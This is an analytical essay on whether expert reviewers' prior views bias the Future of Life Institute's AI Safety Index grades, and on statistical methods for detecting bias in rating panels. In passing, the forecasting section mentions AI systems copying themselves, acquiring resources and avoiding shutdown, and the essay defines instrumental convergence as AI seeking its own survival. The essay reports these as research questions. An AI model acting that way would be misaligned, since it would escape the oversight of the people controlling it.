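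Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability, and Amodei hopes for tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems". A reviewer who thinks this is the wrong goal could give the company less credit than a reviewer who thinks it is the right one, even if they agree on how good the research is.

One reviewer also criticized alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. The reviewer thought it inadequate as a primary strategy because some of the worst harms so far, including suicides, may have come from overly agreeable models. FLI credits interpretability research in its criteria and asks companies for a plan to solve alignment, so at least some of the panel doesn't simply share FLI's outlook.

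FLI's summary makes the panel sound more united than the detailed findings do.

| Words quoted | In the detailed findings | In the key findings |
|---|---|---|
| "entirely inadequate" | One reviewer on Anthropic's plan, which the same reviewer called "sensible" | "Panelists" on efforts by four companies |
| "undermined safety frameworks across the board" | One reviewer on Anthropic's retreat | "Reviewers" on retreats by four companies |
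| "detection is not prevention" | One reviewer on interpretability | No number given, on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning |

Other reviewers may have used the same words in comments that FLI didn't publish. If not, FLI presented individual opinions as collective ones, and in the first case it also dropped a compliment. The summary can't have affected the grades, because the reviewers had already given them. But journalists are more likely to read the key findings than the detailed ones, and these changes all make the panel's verdict sound harsher.

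The Future of Life Institute also chose two reviewers, Russell and Krueger, to quote by name on the Index's web page. Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The page does not quote Li, Maharaj, Trager or Zeng.

Promises to pause show how a policy view can affect a grade. Anthropic committed to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, but now makes delay depend partly on what competitors do. It argues that the danger depends on several developers and that strict measures by one of them could backfire. FLI reports that the panel wants companies to keep the promise regardless of what competitors do. Yet FLI's 2023 letter asked for a pause that would "include all key actors", which is closer to Anthropic's new position than to the panel's.

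Reviewers can fairly mark Anthropic down for abandoning a commitment, whatever they think of pauses. The grading scale doesn't specify how far to lower the grade, so that will probably depend on whether they find Anthropic's argument convincing.

FLI's staff can also introduce opinions through the evidence. In the Existential Safety sheet, they wrote that Anthropic had arguably become "the leading driver of the superintelligence race". Several reviewers later described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. The sheet may have influenced the reviewers, or they may already have held that view.

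Any of these could have let bias in, but none of them proves that bias changed a grade. Some of the results don't fit simple favouritism. The panel put Anthropic first overall despite that description, and it gave Z.ai an F for Existential Safety although Z.ai's chief executive had signed FLI's statement. These grades could still have come from a panel that was too harsh on everyone, or from a fair panel grading nine companies that deserved them. Judging which is more likely would require knowing how much experts' prior views change the scores they give to the same evidence.

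## How far do experts' prior views move their scores?

Researchers can measure the effect of experts' views by giving many of them copies of a text that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the conclusion or the author. They have also compared what people with opposing views find in the same data, and what they expect from AI after hearing each other's arguments.

### Same text, different conclusion or author

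*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two peer-review experiments. They come closest to the work of the AI Safety Index's panel because the experts had to judge the quality of other people's work. In the older one, Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Some psychologists read that the activists had higher well-being than other students, while others read an otherwise identical manuscript that reported the opposite. Left-leaning psychologists ranked the manuscript higher when it reported that the activists had higher well-being.

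Finseraas and colleagues had Norwegian researchers evaluate an invented study of relations between a country's majority and its minorities. Researchers whose copy reached a left-liberal conclusion rated the study's design more highly, although everyone saw the same design. A larger panel would not have removed this bias, because the researchers shared it.

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, varied the author named for a statement instead of its conclusion. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the statements came from prominent mainstream economists. For a given statement, each economist was randomly shown a mainstream name, a less mainstream name or no name. For one statement, the two possible names were Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud.

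Agreement was 0.26 points (22% of a standard deviation) lower with the less mainstream name and 0.41 points (35% of a standard deviation) lower with no name. Yet 82% of the same economists said people should reject an argument only on its substance.

The main objection is that an author's name carries information, since someone who can't check a claim may reasonably put more trust in an author with a good record. Javdani and Chang reply that if the names only signalled reliability, economists of all political views should have reacted to them the same way. The table shows how far agreement fell in each group, in standard deviations.

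| Economist's own politics | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Centre | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Far right | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The less mainstream authors were often to the left of the mainstream ones, and economists on the far right reacted to them nearly eight times as strongly as economists on the far left did. The effect of removing the author's name did not clearly vary with the economists' politics.

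This is good evidence that experts' outlook affects how they treat a source, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A right-wing economist may have concluded from years of reading that left-wing authors are unreliable. Whether acting on that conclusion is a bias depends on whether it is correct.

Even when every statement was attributed to a mainstream source, economists on the far right agreed 0.61 standard deviations less than those on the far left. Javdani and Chang call this a clear sign of ideological bias, which goes too far because some statements concerned matters such as fairness, where people with different values can disagree without misreading evidence. Grades for AI companies also mix evidence with values, so a gap between two reviewers wouldn't by itself show that either had made a mistake.

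FLI's reviewers see the company's name above every column of evidence. If names affect them as they affected the economists, they would give the same policy less credit at a company they distrust than at one they admire.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Grading also involves deciding which evidence matters most. An earlier experiment by Breznau and two other researchers left such decisions to the participants, 158 social scientists working in 71 teams. Each team used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the participants said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models, whose results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

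Borjas and Breznau compared the results with the teams' views. In the table, a positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social programmes. The referee scores come from other participants, who rated descriptions of each team's method without seeing the team's results or knowing which team it was.

| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Average referee score |
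|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Against | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

The average estimates from teams at the two extremes differ by only 0.033, but teams that opposed immigration got a significantly negative estimate 11.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% for teams that favoured it. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, the difference in averages grew to 0.085, which is like moving from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd.

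They traced about two-thirds of this difference to combinations of five choices, including which countries and survey years to use and whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by net arrivals per year. A team could defend each choice on its own, and its results could lean towards its opinion without anyone falsifying anything.

The finding is now disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argue that a coding error effectively left out 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. When they put those teams back, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weighting from an earlier paper Breznau co-wrote.

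The problem with the four teams comes from the adjustment for disciplines. Each was the only team in its category, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a Substack account of the dispute. A model that estimates a separate average for every category fits such a team perfectly, whatever its result, so the team can't affect the estimate for ideology. Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect was significant in three of them, the original and two close variants.

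In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau reply that the claim of a coding error is false and that nothing in the comment warrants a correction. In a preprint of the reply, listed under Breznau and Borjas (2026), they also accuse Auspurg and Brüderl of bias, because the two have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. This is weak evidence of bias, since people who check published work tend to pick results they already doubt.

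The critics have the better case on the size of the effect. The gap is small in the raw data and becomes large only after adjusting for disciplines. Borjas and Breznau give reasons for this adjustment, such as differences in how each discipline trains its researchers, but these reasons don't explain why it should make the gap so much larger. They also acknowledge that nine teams are too few to say much about opponents of immigration, and that the teams' views weren't randomly assigned.

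No one disputes the spread of results, but part of it has an innocent explanation. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) points out that the data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, covering areas from pensions to housing. Teams that chose different measures were therefore testing different hypotheses. Something similar can happen on the Index's panel, where one reviewer may treat Governance & Accountability as mostly about whistleblowing and another may treat it as mostly about legal structure.

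### Researchers and their favourite therapies

Psychotherapy has the longest record of research on how experts' prior views affect their results. The people who run a trial often prefer one of the treatments, and many invented it or trained the therapists who deliver it. The allegiance effect is experts' tendency to reach results that favour the side or theory they are attached to.

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 earlier meta-analyses of trials. The correlation between researchers' allegiance and trial results was 0.26, so allegiance could account for about 7% of the variation in results (0.26 squared). The correlation varied with whether the meta-analysts themselves favoured the hypothesis that allegiance causes bias.

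Researchers' preferences would also correlate with trial results if researchers preferred treatments that work. A psychologist who has watched one therapy succeed and another fail will come to favour the first, and a fair trial will then confirm that preference. If this explains the correlation, the trials are accurate, and correcting their results for allegiance would make them less accurate.

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this explanation, that researchers simply prefer the therapies that work better. They used 29 comparisons of therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder, all versions of the same approach, and assumed the therapies were equally effective. If the explanation were right, researchers' preferences should not have predicted outcomes in these comparisons, but their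 allegiance to a therapy still explained 12% of the variation. If the therapies did differ slightly in effectiveness, though, that difference could account for some of the link.

In *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, Zimmerman and Marcus (2024) found 19 pairs of studies that had compared the same two therapies for the same disorder but whose researchers favoured opposite therapies. They counted a pair as a sign of bias if each study found its researchers' favourite better, or if one did and the other found a tie. Ten pairs met this test. The dissertation *Allegiance Association or Bias?* reports the same count. It adds that the pattern appeared in five of the seven best-matched pairs, while true differences between the therapies seemed the best explanation for a minority of pairs. But a win in one study and a tie in another can easily happen by chance when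 trials are small, so the result is suggestive at most.

Other reviews suggest that allegiance has more effect where researchers have more freedom. In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), which covers 79 comparisons of therapies, the association between allegiance and results was stronger in trials with weaker methods. Part of it came from differences in the quality of the treatments compared, since a preferred therapy, like a drug, can look better when it is tested against a poor alternative.

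Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 240 trials. The odds ratio in favour of a therapy was 1.31 times as high when a co-author had a stake in it, such as having developed it (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). A therapy with an odds ratio of 2.0 in other trials would therefore have one of about 2.6 in trials co-written by its supporters. The multiple rose from 1.31 to 2.39 when the supporter had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists.

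Dragioti and colleagues also separated the trials by whether anyone had checked that the therapists delivered the treatment as intended. The ratio was 1.54 in trials without such checks and 0.99, or essentially no effect, in trials with them. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

Studies don't always find an allegiance effect. Dragioti and colleagues found no significant effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common therapy in their data. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a review of trials that compared humanistic therapies with other kinds, found that allegiance mattered for two of five outcomes, fewer than expected.

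Allegiance therefore probably has a moderate effect in psychotherapy, though the effect differs greatly from one area to another. Its size can't be applied to the Index, because a researcher who runs a trial can influence the treatment, the therapists and the choice of comparison treatment, while a reviewer for FLI only reads and grades evidence. FLI's staff are more like the researcher, because they choose what the reviewers read.

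### How far apart experts on AI are

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much experts' beliefs about AI's danger differ and whether discussion brings them together. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, recruited 22 people who disagreed about that danger. The concerned group were specialists in the field. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

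The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the project.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

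The two groups disagreed much less about the next few years than about what would follow. The sceptics expected the most powerful systems to arrive more slowly and people to adapt to them, and they were wary of forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe. The concerned group gave more weight to arguments about what would happen once machines outperformed people. Over a thousand years, the groups' forecasts were surprisingly close, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

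The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. It also can't separate the effect of outlook from that of occupation, because the concerned participants were all specialists and most of the sceptics weren't. But the participants spent weeks on the same arguments and still ended up far apart, which suggests that FLI's practice of giving all its reviewers the same sheets may not bring their views together.

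Field (2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Many respondents knew little about the arguments, however. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who doubt the danger may see no reason to read about it, and a single survey isn't enough to establish which.

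A panel of concerned experts would not necessarily be more alarmed than the people it grades, because the companies disagree about the danger almost as much as the experts do. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%, which is higher than the concerned group's median, although the two figures use different definitions. Mensch calls warnings about extreme risks a distraction and would presumably be closer to the sceptics.

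### Which grades depend most on outlook

None of these studies measured how a reviewer's outlook affects a company's grade, but they make some effect likely and suggest it is larger for some grades than for others.

Two people who disagree completely about AI can still agree on whether a company's website has a whistleblowing policy. They may argue about whether a short summary counts as a policy, but their views on superintelligence won't help them decide. Those views do matter when they judge whether a company's plan for controlling advanced AI is adequate, because the answer depends on how much danger the plan has to deal with.

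Suppose two reviewers agree that a plan would remove 90% of the danger, and that a remaining risk above 0.1% is unacceptable. One starts from the concerned group's 20% and the other from the sceptics' 0.12%. (Those figures are for AI as a whole and not for one company, but they show the size of the problem.)

| | Concerned reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the plan | 20% | 0.12% |
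| Risk with the plan | 2% | 0.012% |
| Verdict | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Share of the danger a plan must remove to pass | 99.5% | 17% |

The two experts have read the same evidence in the same way and applied the same standard, but one fails the company and the other passes it. Neither has been careless or unfair. More detailed evidence about the plan wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the plan.

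In the forensic experiment, experts' scores depended more on which side they thought had hired them when the instrument left more to their judgement. The effect of allegiance in psychotherapy research was likewise strongest where methods were loose. So reviewers' outlook should matter most in Existential Safety, where FLI asks about plans for systems that don't exist yet, and less in Information Sharing, apart from the indicators that reward particular opinions. It should matter even less in the Stanford transparency index, which scores each disclosure separately. FLI's reviewers give one grade to a whole domain, so even a plain fact, such as a missing policy, affects the grade only as much as each reviewer thinks it should.

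Reviewers' prior views should also affect the level of the grades more than the ranking of the companies. A reviewer who thinks the danger is grave will expect more of every company, and if that lowers every grade equally, the ranking stays the same.

A severe reviewer who gives one company an F can't give a worse company anything lower, so harsh grading can hide differences at the bottom of the scale. The six companies with an F for Existential Safety may all have deserved it, but a more lenient panel might have graded some of them higher than others.

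The companies' ranking can also change if reviewers' outlook affects what they value. For example, two reviewers could agree on every score for three imaginary companies on two subjects, but rank the companies differently because they weight the subjects differently.

| Company | Work on catastrophic risk | Work on present-day harm | Grade if catastrophic risk counts for 70% | Grade if present-day harm counts for 70% |
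|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.85 | 2.65 |
| Second | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| Third | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 2.20 |

The second and third companies swap ranks, while the first leads either way because it does at least as well as the others on both subjects. FLI limits this problem by weighting the six domains equally, but reviewers still choose their own weights within each domain.

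Some beliefs are about particular kinds of company. One reviewer may think that releasing a model's weights is reckless because nobody can recall them, while another thinks openness makes AI safer because more people can inspect it. The first reviewer would give lower grades to Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, but not to Anthropic. Mistral alleges this kind of bias, which would affect the ranking.

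### When harsh graders are right

Experts who understand a danger may grade harshly because the danger is real. A fire inspector who fails more buildings than the owners would like isn't necessarily biased, and nobody would add an inspector who doubts the risk of fire just to balance the inspection. Field's survey gives this argument some support, since the experts who worried least also knew least about the arguments.

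But people often take up AI safety because they are already worried, so their agreement may partly reflect who chose to enter the field rather than what they learned there. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also can't be dismissed as uninformed, because they spent the project discussing the case for concern with people who believed it. Their forecasting record counts in their favour too, although it comes from questions settled within a few years, and no one has a record of predicting what AI will do by 2100.

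The psychotherapy researchers also had trouble telling whether experts favoured a treatment out of bias or because it worked. They made some progress by finding therapies they could assume were equally good. No two AI companies are known to be equally safe, so neither the graders' critics nor their defenders can use that kind of test.

An expert who is right about the danger would still have grounds for only part of a grade. A computer scientist may understand very well how an AI system could escape control but have no special insight into whether a company's board would delay a profitable launch. The studies of economists and psychologists show that experts can be swayed by a name or a welcome conclusion, even in their own subject.

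The low grades in Existential Safety are therefore only as convincing as the panel's view of the danger. A reader who puts the risk near 20% can take them at face value, but one who puts it near 0.12% has good reason to discount them. Mistral's lack of a published safety framework should interest both readers equally, since that finding doesn't depend on the panel's view.

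## How can bias in an expert panel be detected?

Two reviewers with different views of AI can give the same safety plan different grades. An outsider who sees only the final grade can't tell how much it depends on the panel rather than the plan. Exam boards and political scientists have the same problem when they ask experts to mark essays or rate democracies, and they have developed several ways to look for bias. Most of these compare reviewers with one another, so they can't reveal an error that all the reviewers make.

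### Agreement between reviewers

The simplest check is inter-rater agreement, or how closely reviewers' scores match when they grade the same evidence. Suppose three reviewers grade six companies, with a B worth 3 points, a C worth 2 and a D worth 1.

| Company | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | C | B |
| 3 | C | C | B |
| 4 | C | C | C |
| 5 | D | D | C |
| 6 | D | D | D |

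Ana and Ben agree on five of the six companies, or 83%. Some of that could be luck, since two people who handed out these letters at random would also match now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer uses each letter. Ana gives each letter to a third of the companies. Ben gives a B to one in six, a C to half and a D to a third. By chance, they would match on 1/3 × 1/6 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3 of the companies. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.75. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

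The basic version treats a B versus a C as the same amount of disagreement as an A versus an F. A weighted version gives partial credit for grades that are close, which suits a scale with steps as small as C to C+.

Cohen's kappa compares only two reviewers. The intraclass correlation (ICC) covers a whole panel by splitting the variance of the grades into three parts: real differences between companies, differences in reviewers' severity, and leftover noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain two versions of it. The "absolute agreement" version is

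ICC = company variance / (company variance + severity variance + noise variance)

For Ana, Ben and Cal, absolute agreement is 0.556 / (0.556 + 0.044 + 0.122), or 0.77. Consistency, which leaves out the severity variance (0.044), is 0.82. When consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some reviewers are probably harsher than others. Here Cal is the most generous and Ben the harshest.

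Now suppose that Ben becomes half a grade harsher, or that all three reviewers do.

| | Kappa, Ana and Ben | ICC, absolute agreement | ICC, consistency | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grades | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 2.06 |
| Only Ben half a grade lower | 0 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 1.89 |
| Everyone half a grade lower | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.56 |

When only Ben changes, Ana and Ben no longer give any company the same grade, and their kappa falls to zero. When everyone changes, the companies lose half a grade and all three statistics stay the same. Liljequist and colleagues make the general point that adding one constant to every score leaves the ICC unchanged. Agreement statistics can therefore reveal that one reviewer is harsher than the others, but not that the whole panel is harsh. A reviewer who was right when everyone else was wrong would also lower them.

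A harsh panel can look more united than a fair one because nobody can give less than an F. If three reviewers would have given a weak company a D, a D- and an F, and each becomes a full letter harsher, all three will give it an F.

The ICC also depends on which companies the panel grades. Suppose reviewers' grades for any one company have a variance of 0.36. If the variance between companies is 0.72, the ICC is 0.67. If the companies are more alike, with a variance of 0.09, the ICC falls to 0.20, even though the reviewers disagree no more than before. A grader could raise its ICC just by adding a few very bad companies.

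Whether consistency or absolute agreement matters depends on how readers use the grades. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest in a ranking, but a fixed cut-off needs absolute agreement. The AI Safety Index has both a ranking and cut-offs, so FLI would need to publish both measures. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* describes a plan to report both for ratings of scientific journals' policies, for a similar reason.

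Training graders doesn't guarantee that they will agree. In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes analysed how pairs of trained specialists marked essays from a test of German as a foreign language on a four-level scale. The share of identical marks ranged from 70% for one pair to 10% for another.

One pair of markers gave the same mark to only 5 of 21 essays. In all 16 disagreements the same person gave the higher mark, so the two ranked the essays in much the same order but one was more severe. Eckes warns of an "agreement–accuracy paradox", in which two markers may agree closely because they are equally severe and still both be wrong.

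### How uncertain an average is

FLI publishes each company's score to two decimal places, which suggests more precision than a panel of seven can provide. The standard error estimates how much a panel's average would typically change if different reviewers from the same pool did the grading. It is the standard deviation of the reviewers' grades divided by the square root of the number of reviewers.

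Suppose seven reviewers grade a company in one domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, or about two steps on the letter scale. The standard error is 0.6 / √7, or 0.23, compared with about 0.3 for a step between letters. An average of 2.0 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.45 to 2.55, which runs from a D+ to a C+. (The interval is wider than two standard errors each way because seven grades give only a rough idea of the spread.)

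If the whole pool of reviewers would give a company a score of 2.15, in the middle of the range for a C, only about half of such panels would give it a C. The rest would give it a higher or lower grade.

The overall score is more precise if reviewers' errors differ from domain to domain, because errors in different domains then partly cancel. If errors in the six domains are independent, the standard error of the overall score is 0.23 / √6, or 0.09. If each reviewer is equally harsh in all six, it stays at 0.23. The actual standard error is probably between these two values, and only someone with the individual grades could calculate it.

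Adding reviewers would reduce the standard error, but slowly. With a standard deviation of 0.6, a panel needs 16 reviewers to bring the standard error down to 0.15, or half a step. A 95% interval of half a step either way would require about 62 reviewers, and there may not be that many people who are both qualified and willing.

When the same reviewers grade two companies, their severity cancels out of the comparison. The grading organization should therefore calculate the difference between the two companies' scores for each reviewer, then find the standard error of those differences.

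Some rating projects publish this uncertainty. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate political conditions in countries worldwide. According to V-Dem's *Methodology*, users can be confident that a difference between two scores isn't due to measurement error when their confidence intervals don't overlap. With a standard error of 0.23 and intervals of one standard error each way, two companies' scores would have to be more than 0.45 points apart for their intervals not to overlap.

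A small standard error doesn't mean a panel is right, because the standard error doesn't measure bias shared by the whole pool of possible reviewers. FLI also picks its reviewers deliberately, so it isn't clear what pool they represent.

### Measuring each reviewer's severity

Comparing reviewers' average grades is a poor way to find the harsh ones, because a reviewer may have graded worse companies or harder domains. The many-facet Rasch model, which exam boards use, separates these influences. The Council of Europe chapter gives it in a form that fits company grades if "company" replaces "examinee" and "domain" replaces "criterion":

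ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that a reviewer gives grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below. θ is the company's quality, β is the difficulty of the domain, α is the reviewer's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to get grade k instead of the one below. The natural logarithm, ln, converts the odds to a scale on which these terms can be added and subtracted.

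Suppose a company is on the border between a D and a C, so that a reviewer of average severity (α = 0) is equally likely to give either. Choosing between those two grades, a reviewer with a severity of 1 would give the C 27% of the time, while one with a severity of −1 would give it 73% of the time. A computer program finds the values of θ, β, α and τ that best fit the actual grades.

Eckes found two essay markers who looked equally strict because their raw averages were almost the same, 3.45 and 3.48, but one had received stronger essays. After adjustment for this difference, they would have given a typical essay 3.15 and 3.94. Across all 18 markers, the gap in severity between the harshest and the most lenient was nearly a third of the gap in ability between the best and worst examinees shown.

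The model needs links between reviewers. If one reviewer scores some of the same work as a second, and the second scores other work alongside a third, the model can compare all three, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) applied the model to 142,030 marks from a British clinical exam for doctors. In that exam, two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark independently, and these pairings linked 1,259 examiners.

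Severity accounted for about 12% of the variance in the model, and candidates' ability for 87%. Adjusting for severity would have left 95.9% of results unchanged, turned a fail into a pass for 2.6% of candidates, and turned a pass into a fail for 1.5%. So severity can change the result for a few people near the cut-off even when it makes little difference to most.

In the AI Safety Index, adjusting for how harshly each reviewer grades would rarely change the order of companies, because the same people grade all nine within a domain. The adjustment would help more with comparisons between domains, which may have had different reviewers. It would use the grades of anyone who reviewed both domains to link the two panels.

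The model can find other problems. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) lists five: severity, avoiding the ends of the scale, random marking, the halo effect, and severity that varies with whom or what the reviewer is marking. The last is relevant to Mistral's complaint, because adding a term for each combination of reviewer and company could show whether one reviewer is especially harsh on developers that release their models' weights.

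But if all the reviewers are especially harsh on open developers, the program will attribute the low grades to the developers. It will do the same if the reviewers are too harsh on every company. Eckes set the markers' average severity to zero, because the equation has no unique solution without a rule of this kind. An "adjusted" score is therefore the score an average member of the panel would have given. If the average member is half a grade too harsh, the adjusted score will be half a grade too low.

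A panel of seven also produces little data for the program to analyze. Even if everyone graded everything, there would be 378 grades, and only six for each combination of reviewer and company. Many of those would be Fs, which contain little information about a reviewer's severity because even lenient reviewers give an F to a company that is bad enough. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of the manual for a program that fits the model, adds that the model treats each reviewer as an independent expert. Reviewers aren't independent if they discuss the companies with each other or all read the same persuasive summary.

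### Thresholds and invented cases

The problem is harder for V-Dem, because about five experts rate each country in each year and most of them rate only one country. In *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) use the example of freedom from political killings, which experts rate on five levels from "not respected" to "fully respected", to show that "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly'", meaning that two experts may understand the same levels differently.

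V-Dem therefore estimates where each expert draws the line between levels. In its model, a country has a true value z on a continuous scale. Each expert perceives that value with some error, whose typical size is σ. The expert then compares the perceived value with a personal set of thresholds, τ, and reports the level it falls into. The probability that an expert chooses level k is

P(k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

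where F gives the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below a certain value. Suppose the true value is 0, σ is 1 for both Mary and Bob, and the threshold between "somewhat" and "mostly" is 0.5 for Mary and −0.5 for Bob. Mary will choose "mostly" or better 31% of the time and Bob 69%, although they see the same country equally well.

In the Rasch model above, a harsh reviewer is equally harsh at every point on the scale. V-Dem's version allows for a reviewer who is strict about giving an A but lenient about passing a weak company. It also estimates σ separately for each expert and gives more weight to those who seem more reliable.

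To compare experts across countries, V-Dem needs cases that several of them have rated. Some experts rate a second country over a long period, and others rate several more countries for a single year. Few people know enough countries to provide all the overlap V-Dem needs, so since 2016 it has also used anchoring vignettes. These are short descriptions of invented cases, with no country names or dates, that every expert can rate. If Mary rates an invented country "somewhat" and Bob rates it "mostly", the difference must come from Mary and Bob, because both have the same information.

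Pemstein and colleagues write the vignettes, which describe invented cases, to fall near the borders between levels, where differences in thresholds are easiest to see. Good vignettes are hard to write. When experts disagree about how to order the cases, a vignette is little help in measuring thresholds. In 2018 the team replaced about a fifth of the vignettes because they performed badly.

Shared cases also revealed that a whole group of experts had different standards from the others. Historians who rated countries before 1900 also rated the years 1900 to 1920, which V-Dem's other experts had covered. Many historians gave higher scores for those years than the other experts did, probably because they were comparing them with the harsher governments of the nineteenth century. V-Dem now allows for this in its estimates.

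Graders of AI companies could differ in a similar way. The same testing may seem impressive to a grader who compares the company with its competitors but poor to one who compares it with a nuclear power station.

FLI could write ten vignettes about invented companies and have its panel grade them along with the real ones. It could then give the same vignettes to people outside the panel, such as insurers, safety engineers in other industries and researchers who doubt that AI is very dangerous. If the panel gave an invented company a D and the outsiders gave it a C+, readers would know that the panel's standards were harsher. Agreement statistics can't show this, because they use only the panel's own grades.

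The vignettes wouldn't settle whose standard was correct. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model "largely assumes away the potential for systematic rater biases" other than differences in thresholds. It treats experts' perceptions as right on average. If they aren't, giving more weight to reliable experts can make the results less accurate, because experts count as reliable when their ratings fit those of the others. If all but one of the reviewers on a panel shared a bias, the unbiased reviewer would seem the least reliable, and their ratings would get the least weight.

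V-Dem also predicts each expert's ratings for the latest year from that expert's past behaviour and the other experts' new ratings, then checks how far the actual ratings differ from the prediction. FLI could do the same for the four reviewers who have graded every edition. The comparison would show if a reviewer had suddenly become much harsher on one company, and FLI could ask why.

### Hiding or changing company names

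To test whether a company's reputation affects its grade, a grader could also have reviewers grade the same evidence with and without company names, then compare the results. Different reviewers should grade the two versions, or the same reviewers should grade them a long time apart, because people remember what they have read.

Famous companies are hard to disguise. An expert who reads that nine biologists and two chemists probed a model may well recognise Anthropic's documentation, and evidence about a French developer of open models points clearly to Mistral. Removing such details would also remove some of the evidence. A grader can at least ask reviewers to guess the company, then compare the grades of those who guessed correctly with the grades of those who didn't. This comparison fails if nearly everyone guesses correctly, because too few reviewers remain in the other group.

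Hiding company names works better when reviewers see small pieces of evidence, because few people could identify a company from two paragraphs of its whistleblowing policy. A grader could also give each company a different code in each domain, so that a reviewer who admired "Company 4" for its research wouldn't know which whistleblowing policy was from the same company. If a company's grades then became less alike across domains, a halo effect had probably influenced the earlier grades.

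Randomising the company name is a stronger test. Half the reviewers would read a policy under Anthropic's name and half would read the same policy under Meta's, as in the experiment with economists that attributed one statement to different authors. Because the names are assigned at random, a large enough difference in grades can be attributed to the name. This test also works only for documents the reviewers don't already know, because they have to believe the label.

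A panel of seven is far too small for such a test unless each member grades many short documents. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, about 63 people would need to read each version to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. Detecting a difference of 0.5 points would take about 23 people per version. A grader could recruit a larger group of outsiders, but the results would not show whether the panel itself is biased.

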